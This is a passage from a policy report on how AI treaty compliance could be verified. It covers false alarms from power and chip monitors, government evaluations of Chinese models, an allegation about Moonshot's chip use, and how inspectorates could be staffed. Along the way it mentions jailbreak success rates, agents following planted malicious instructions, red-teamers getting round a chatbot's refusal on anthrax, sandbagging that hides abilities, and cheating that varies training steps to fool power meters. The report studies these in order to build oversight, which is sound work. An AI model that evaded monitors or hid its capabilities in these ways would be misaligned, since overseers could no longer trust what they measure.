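A different kind of check helps much more. Suppose that after each alarm the verifier re-runs a sample of the site's declared work. In this example, which uses invented figures, 90% of the sites that were secretly training fail the check, as do 1% of those that were not. If the check's errors are independent of the meter's, 1.1 of the 110 false alarms and 7.8 of the 8.7 real ones remain, so about 88% of the remaining cases are real.

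The benefit of a second check shrinks quickly if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, a current probe on the chips might respond to the nightly batches just as the power meter does. The table includes a case where the second check confirms 30% of the false alarms.

| Situation | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter only, one site cheats | 110 | 8.7 | 7% |
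| Power meter only, ten sites cheat | 109 | 87 | 44% |
| One site cheats, independent second check | 1.1 | 7.8 | 88% |
| One site cheats, second check shares some errors | 33 | 7.8 | 19% |

The second row shows how much the answer depends on the number of states or companies that cheat, which no laboratory can measure. If nobody cheated, every alarm would be false. A government that already distrusts its rival will assume more cheating and so treat the same alarm as stronger evidence. This is one reason for the parties to agree on a standard of proof before a dispute arises.

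### Thousands of chips

Sensors on individual chips multiply the number of checks. The monitor that Kimpson tested on a single chip raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a data centre with 10,000 of them behaved the same way, the verifier would receive:

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms a day

Because this rate is based on one alarm, it is very uncertain. Standard statistics for rare events give a 95% confidence interval of about 700 to 150,000 alarms a day. The rate also depends on the monitor's alarm settings. With other settings, the same recordings produced up to four alarms while the chip was idle.

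The verifier could not investigate 27,000 alarms a day and would not need to, because a training run large enough to break a compute cap uses thousands of chips at once. If false alarms were independent and lasted ten seconds each, only about three of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, or about 18 at the top of the uncertainty range. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would stand out. The verifier would still need to rule out shared causes, such as a software update that changed every chip's behaviour on the same night.

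### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

No state has yet faced a formal accusation under an AI treaty. The closest precedents are CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, in which one government published technical findings about another country's AI.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. In CAISI's announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party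 narratives as the American models did, though Beijing would dispute what counts as such a narrative.

The jailbreak figures may well be correct, since other testers can download the models and try the same technique. But CAISI belongs to Lutnick's Commerce Department, and a finding presented with a sales pitch for American products will not persuade a Chinese official. The department has also influenced when results are published. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce's leaders could not decide what to do.

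CAISI's later work was more careful. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly.

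To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

After rescaling, DeepSeek V4's score was 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5's was 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

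The gap came largely from particular tests. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97%, close to the American models. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. DeepSeek therefore cannot check whether the questions were fair or the answers were marked correctly. In a treaty case, CAISI could let a neutral institute run the private test, or publish a random sample of the questions and stop using those.

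*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was published on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved on about half.

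The two institutes said that they ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and that their overall estimate of its hacking ability rested on one benchmark. They also said that they had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison does not show what the public versions would do. The small number of attempts adds more uncertainty, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate of anything from 0.3% to 45%.

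Moonshot has since released the model's weights, according to TechInformed, so anyone, including Moonshot, can repeat the public parts of the test. This gives the developer a practical way to reply, but not a formal one. The IAEA reported Syria's explanations and answered them, but none of CAISI's announcements about these models includes a response from the developer.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary on the May summit and not a reply to CAISI, gives a Chinese view of the wider argument. It describes American talk of a lead as a way of negotiating from strength, and cites a Stanford report in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. CAISI's eight-month figure and Stanford's 2.7% measure different things, so both can be accurate,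 and two governments could argue indefinitely if each quoted the figure that suited it.

### The allegation about chips in Thailand

On 22 July 2026, the day before the assessment of Kimi K3 appeared, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot in a post on X of using restricted American chips. Stan (2026), in *White House*, quotes him as writing that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

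This resembles a treaty accusation more closely than CAISI's tests do, because it concerns what a company did with chips in a particular place. It also bundles together several claims that call for different evidence:

- Sales records and serial numbers could show that Moonshot acquired the servers.
- The Thai data centre's customer records could show that Moonshot used chips there.
- Only job logs, saved versions of a model or a witness could show that it used them for training.
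- Whether any of this broke the law depends on the rules in force at the time.

Kratsios hedged only the claim about training, which he called "likely". In the quoted remarks, he did not say which model Moonshot had trained on the chips. ChinaTechNews.com's reprint dropped the "likely" and added the model in its headline, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to the reprint.

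The legal claim is also open to question. The United States barred sales of these chips to Chinese companies, but renting time on chips in another country is not the same as buying them. Washington did not announce a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips until November, after which Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information. If the new rule was needed to stop such deals, using chips in Thailand in July may not have been illegal by itself.

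The public had little to examine beyond the reported claims, which included a chip and a country but no building, dates or quantity, so neither outsiders nor Moonshot could test them directly. To clear itself, Moonshot would have had to show where it trained Kimi K3 by opening its training records to somebody. Inspectors would also have needed permission from Thailand, which was not accused of wrongdoing.

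More detailed evidence emerged in November about a different place. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on financing documents. According to the documents, Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, which describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputed the documents and denied any business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an American export licence.

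These documents make it more plausible that Moonshot sought restricted chips, but they do not confirm the claim about Thailand and would not prove a large training run. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 32 servers would hold 256. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the chips together would need about 450 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the invented treaty requires a declaration.

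The change to the records shows why custody matters, because a reader cannot tell whether somebody corrected a mistake or removed evidence. If treaty parties had exchanged fingerprints of such records when they were created, as in the schemes for training logs described earlier, a verifier could at least prove what the original contained.

Kratsios may have had good intelligence that he could not publish without exposing its source. The same was true of some evidence against Syria. The United States supplied images of the building, and the IAEA checked them against commercial satellite pictures, obtained its own radar image and compared the site with known reactors before reaching a conclusion. No international body could do that for the allegation against Moonshot, so other governments had to decide whether to trust the White House. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute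 puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that tension between the United States and China was rising within days.

### Which errors matter most

The most worrying error in a capability finding is a missed ability. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts proves that it can complete that attack, but ten failures could have resulted from weak elicitation or sandbagging. Wrong accusations can also happen, for example through faulty marking, but they are relatively easy to correct because the evidence survives. If both sides hold the same fingerprinted copy of the model, a neutral team can repeat the test a year later.

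Wrong accusations are more likely when a model scores close to a treaty's numerical limit. The parties could agree to count a breach only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the limit. This rule would allow the model in the earlier example, which completed 56 of 100 tasks against a limit of 50%. It would also allow some models that do exceed the limit, so the parties might set a lower limit to compensate.

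For a compute finding at a declared site, false alarms are the greater problem because the verifier makes many checks and expects few violations. The computation will also be over before anyone disputes it, so the verifier and the state should each keep a sealed copy of the raw readings from the start. They may also dispute the equipment. Fudan University notes that American rules require certain chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing first, which has increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden back doors. Beijing would have an obvious objection to evidence recorded by such a chip. A separate meter that engineers from both countries had taken apart and inspected would be easier to defend.

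Missing a hidden data centre would do more damage to the treaty than any number of false alarms, but a missed site produces no reading for anyone to dispute. A verifier that demands very strong evidence before acting will miss more of these sites. It can ease this trade-off by requiring stronger evidence for more serious steps. In the example with 300 sites, a single alarm has a 7% chance of being real. That is enough to justify requesting job logs, which would happen about once every three days across the whole system. A failed second check raises the chance to 88% and could justify a visit. The verifier would report the state to other governments only after the visit, with the state's reply attached.

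## The staff and skills of institutes and inspectorates

In the example with 300 data centres, somebody has to request job logs about once every three days, re-run samples of the declared work and visit the sites that fail. The AI institutes employ people who could do parts of this, but the institutes recruited mainly to test models and are small compared with a working inspectorate.

### Budgets and headcounts

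AISI is the biggest of the institutes. Its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls it the world's largest and best-funded team working to understand advanced AI risks. The staff figure in the table comes from AISI itself. The budget is an estimate based on ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which reported that CAISI gets about one-eighth as much as AISI.

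CAISI's staff figure is an upper limit. IFP's analysis of the centre's funding puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43. The Australian budget comes from the Lowy Institute essay, which gives a four-year total. The staff and budget figures for nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's for 2023, and the approximate number of inspectors comes from an IAEA Bulletin.

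| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | About $80 million |
| CAISI (US) | At most about 43 on this budget, not counting staff on loan | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a government technology loan in 2026 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A few dozen at most, judging by the budget | About A$7.5 million |
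| IAEA Department of Safeguards | 848, including roughly 275 inspectors | €190 million, of which states gave €28 million on top of the regular budget |

By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's website uses both names. Its budget may grow. The president requested $27 million for 2027, and IFP recommends at least $84 million and 184 staff. In July, FedScoop reported that US Representative Jay Obernolte had proposed $100 million but withdrawn the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

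For every inspector, the IAEA has about two other safeguards employees, who analyse samples and satellite images, maintain equipment and evaluate what the inspectors bring back. According to the IAEA, its safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other assets on its register in mid-2025, which together had cost more than €259 million. No AI institute has had to look after a comparable stock of equipment.

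The IAEA's figures give a rough idea of how many people an AI inspectorate would need. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about 52 days each. Suppose three inspectors visit each of the 300 data centres four times a year, for three days at a time:

300 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 10,800 inspector-days a year

10,800 ÷ 52 ≈ 208 inspectors

If the inspectorate had the same ratio of inspectors to other staff as the IAEA, it would employ about 640 people. At the IAEA's average spending per employee, it would cost roughly €144 million a year. The visiting schedule is invented, and reliable remote monitoring could reduce the number of visits. MIRI's draft treaty, however, would keep monitors permanently on site, which would take far more people.

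### How the IAEA recruits and trains inspectors

The IAEA's entry-level advertisement, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, calls for a degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. Candidates also need at least five years of relevant experience and must show that they can analyse data and write reports. Field experience is desirable. English is compulsory, and knowledge of another official IAEA language, such as Arabic or Chinese, is an advantage.

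New inspectors then take a compulsory six-month course of ten modules. In the year to June 2025, 11 people completed the course, another 11 began it, and the IAEA held three full inspection exercises. If the IAEA trained 22 people a year, it would need more than nine years to train the 208 inspectors in the example. An AI inspectorate could run bigger classes, but it would first need experienced inspectors to teach them.

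It would also need places to practise. The IAEA held 34 of its 78 staff training courses that year outside its headquarters, mainly at nuclear facilities that member states lent along with facility staff. Trainees use a working plant to learn how to prepare for, carry out and report on an inspection. For AI, governments would have to persuade data-centre operators to let trainees open racks and trace cables, which is easier to arrange before anyone is under suspicion.

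Besides visiting sites, senior inspectors evaluate surveillance footage and data sent from remote equipment, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P4)*. They also coordinate the work in particular countries, lead teams that draw conclusions about whole states, and mentor new inspectors. An AI institute has evaluators who can lead a test of one model, but drawing conclusions about a state requires someone to combine that test with power readings, purchase records and interviews.

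The IAEA's board must approve each inspector's assignment. Inspectors later rotate between divisions, partly to keep them impartial, according to another IAEA job notice. AI evaluators have fewer such protections. AISI and CAISI staff have worked with Anthropic daily during important tests, and this close contact helps them find problems quickly. An inspector who knew an operator's staff that well might be slower to suspect them.

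States can also reject individual inspectors. Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced ones, and in June 2024 the IAEA's board called on it to reverse that decision (IAEA, 2025). States could well reject AI inspectors too. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These are excellent qualifications for running AISI, but China would probably refuse to let a former GCHQ officer into its data centres. A treaty could limit how many inspectors a state may reject, so that it could not exclude all the best ones.

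The inspected states need trained people too. A national office has to collect figures from every plant, check them and compile the declaration. The IAEA says its effectiveness depends largely on these offices, and it trained more than 358 people from 147 states in safeguards during the year to June 2025. Under an AI treaty, someone would have to do the same with companies' chip inventories and training records. AI institutes could do this job without inspecting another country, although they would need legal power to demand the figures.

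### The skills each job needs

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts in London trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. The work takes knowledge of machine learning and safeguards, and someone who knows biology to judge whether the chatbot's answers are dangerous. These skills would not help to find a hidden cable in a data centre.

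| Skill | Use in capability evaluation | Use in compliance verification |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Elicitation, fine-tuning, reading a model's internal activity | Reading training code, re-running training steps |
| Test design | Building tasks and marking rules | The same, if the treaty limits capabilities |
| Cyber and biological expertise | Judging whether a model would help an attacker | Protecting meters and logs from hackers; biology only for some capability limits |
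| Statistics | Uncertainty in scores | Sample sizes and false-alarm rates |
| Secure computing | Protecting models and test questions | Protecting both states' secrets while checking records |
| Adversarial testing | Bypassing safeguards, looking for sandbagging | Trying to fool the verification equipment before a state does |
| Chip and power engineering | Little | Fitting and calibrating meters, recognising altered hardware |
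| Data-centre networking | Little | Fitting taps, finding connections missing from the plans |
| Cryptography | Some, for sealed tests | Fingerprints, signed records and tamper-evident logs |
| Compute accounting | Estimates for single models | Comparing all declared work with what the chips could have done |
| Satellite analysis | None | Looking for undeclared data centres |
| Interviewing | Asking a developer's staff how a model works | Questioning people who may be hiding something |
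| Evidence handling | Keeping logs so that others can repeat a test | Recording custody so that an accused state cannot easily dispute the evidence |

Statistical skills carry over almost unchanged. The sealed-chip pilots and AISI's auditing game also gave some evaluators practice at protecting two parties' secrets and looking for deception.

Adversarial testing carries over less completely. An expert in jailbreaks is used to asking how someone could make a system fail, which is also the right question to ask about a power meter. But the expert would need an electrical engineer to find out whether an operator could falsify the meter's readings with a battery. Verification teams will probably need both specialists, because few people are trained in both fields.

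Most people with the remaining skills work elsewhere. Chipmakers and cloud companies employ the hardware and network engineers, intelligence agencies employ satellite analysts, and police forces, auditors and arms control bodies have experienced interviewers. The institutes could hire such people, but they would be recruiting for a new job more than using the expertise they already have.

### Barely 50 specialists

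Very few people work on technical AI verification. In its August 2026 report, IFP puts the worldwide number at "barely 50", by what it calls optimistic measures. This figure is rough because it depends on whether one counts a cryptographer who spends a day a week on the subject, and any public estimate could miss people doing classified work. Cankaya describes about 40 researchers and others at a single workshop, which suggests a similar scale, although many of the same people are probably in both counts.

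Even if the true number were 150, that would be fewer people than the inspectorate in the example has. These people are also mostly inventing equipment, and a verifier would need others to install it, maintain it and investigate its alarms.

Researchers also need expensive hardware to experiment on, so more money would not immediately solve the problem. IFP estimates that one modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions, more than CAISI's budget for 2026.

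### Where a verifier could find its staff

Retraining evaluators would be the quickest way to get inspectors who can read training code and repeat parts of a training run. A six-month course might be enough to teach them inspection procedure, but it would not make them power engineers, and the IAEA's own course is for people who already have at least five years of relevant experience. If AISI gave up 30 of its roughly 100 technical staff to an inspectorate, it would have to do much less testing while developers are releasing stronger models every few months.

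Inspectors seconded from nuclear or chemical safeguards bodies know how to check a building against a declaration, keep custody of evidence and deal with a host who is stalling, which are the skills evaluators most lack. US agencies can already lend staff to CAISI, and IFP lists such loans among its short-term remedies. But the IAEA has only about 275 inspectors, so lending 20 would take 7% of them away from nuclear work. A few seconded inspectors could do more good by writing procedures and training others than by visiting data centres.

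Industry has many of the engineers, though governments would struggle to pay them. IFP assumed a midpoint salary of $195,200 for CAISI's technical staff, which was the top of the standard federal scale in Washington in 2025, and it expects senior researchers to need more. CAISI can also bring people in temporarily as guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. But if a verifier did the same, an engineer on leave from one chipmaker would learn a great deal about its competitors. The parties could require inspectors to wait a year or two before returning to the industry, but that would make the job harder to fill.

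A separate inspectorate could recruit for the whole list of skills, own its equipment and have no duty to promote any country's companies. But it would take the longest to build, and governments are unlikely to fund hundreds of posts before they have agreed on what to verify. They could start with a small preparatory office that borrows a few evaluators and safeguards inspectors and hires engineers to work with them. According to the Lowy Institute essay, Australia's safeguards office already has the administrative and political experience that an AI equivalent would need.

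### A consortium to build the equipment

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) to address the shortage. CAISI and industry would lead it jointly, and governments, companies and philanthropists would take part. The consortium would set goals for what it should be able to verify and by when, give grants to technical teams, and provide shared hardware that researchers could tamper with and break. It would also advise diplomats on what the technology can do.

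Philanthropists could set up such a body alone, but IFP argues for involving the US government because rival companies may not cooperate closely unless it leads, diplomats know which claims an agreement would need to verify, and official participation from the start would make the technology more credible. IFP also wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build complete prototypes, and cites Project Vela, in which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

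Letting AI companies help design the equipment that would later monitor them is risky, because they would learn its weaknesses. But excluding them would be foolish, because they know how data centres work. Chinese engineers would have even more reason to distrust a device that American companies and an American agency had designed together. IFP recommends that the institutes' international Network collaborate with China and other non-members on common verification methods. This would help if Chinese engineers could examine the devices early enough to change them.

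The consortium would spend some of its money on simple prizes. The organisers would set a precise problem, such as identifying the type of work a chip is doing from its readings, and pay whoever solved it. Entrants would pay for their own hardware, so a prize could start quickly and would cost little if nobody succeeded.

### Mock agreements with prizes for cheating

IFP also proposes a much larger contest in which teams make pretend agreements about their computing, then try to break them. National institutes such as CAISI and AISI could enter, as could AI companies. It would work roughly as follows:

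1. Governments and companies suggest agreements they might one day want.
2. Teams submit designs for verification systems. Judges look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best.
3. Each chosen team gets full control of a small cluster of AI chips and a budget for developing its equipment.
4. The teams run real training or inference under a series of mock agreements. They can put any equipment they like on their own clusters, and on another team's if both agree.
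5. Prizes go to teams that cheat without getting caught, and to teams that prove somebody else cheated.

Each cluster would draw less than about 1 megawatt. At the power use and 2025 prices in the earlier examples, a cluster near that limit could hold about 1,000 H100 chips, costing around $31 million. IFP hopes companies would supply the hardware and philanthropists might help pay for it.

A mock agreement between two teams would give institute staff practice in the parts of verification that ordinary evaluations leave out, including negotiating access and arguing about evidence with someone who may be lying. Suppose the teams agree to use their clusters only for inference for a month, but one secretly trains a model on 50 of its 1,000 chips and varies the size of its training steps to confuse the other's power meter. The second team can ask for logs, re-run samples or request a visit. Like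 a treaty verifier, it has to decide how much evidence justifies an accusation.

The rules would need to discourage reckless accusations. A team might accuse the innocent, as the blue team did in AISI's auditing game, especially if there were a prize for correct accusations and no penalty for wrong ones. The organisers could deduct points for false accusations and include many rounds in which nobody cheats, to measure each team's false-alarm rate.

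Even a well-run contest would not test the search for undeclared data centres, since every team would know where the other clusters are. The organisers could let some teams use a second cluster in secret, but finding one rented server room is not much like searching a country. A government would also put more people and money into cheating than a team competing for a prize would. The results would therefore be more convincing when a system failed than when it survived.

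### Should the institutes take on the work?

The main argument for using the institutes is that they already exist. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and, according to its job advertisement, direct access to the prime minister's office. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified facilities, which a new body might take years to arrange. Both institutes know the leading developers' staff and have dealt with their lawyers. If two governments wanted to verify a modest agreement at short notice, such as one requiring named models to pass certain tests, no other body would be better prepared.

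IFP proposes building on these relations by placing CAISI staff inside AI companies. These staff would see research projects and internal deployments that evaluators now usually miss, and could help write an accurate declaration. IFP also proposes letting CAISI sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidise the computing their alignment teams use. That may be a good way to improve safety, but it would make CAISI a funder of the companies whose declarations it had to check.

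The institutes' size and instability are weaknesses for inspection work. ABC News reported that the government hired a CAISI director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI. An inspectorate needs people who stay long enough to notice when a declaration conflicts with one from three years earlier.

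CAISI also has duties that conflict with neutral verification. NIST says these include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. CAISI's independence has since become more doubtful. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. If so, Kratsios may already have been helping to run CAISI in July, when he publicly accused Moonshot while CAISI was testing the company's model.

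ABC News noted that some observers think moving closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. That might well help it test American models, but it would make CAISI's findings about a Chinese company much less persuasive in Beijing, however careful the technical work. Australia's institute has fewer such conflicts, but on A$7.5 million a year it could contribute only a small team.

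An institute that depends on developers' goodwill would find it hard to inspect them as well, even in a neutral country. AISI's testers did not have access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and AISI had no legal means of demanding it. If the same institute also inspected data centres and reported a company for an undeclared training run, its evaluators could lose early access to that company's next model. A treaty could oblige developers to admit inspectors, but the evaluators would still need the company's consent unless the treaty also covered ordinary testing before release.
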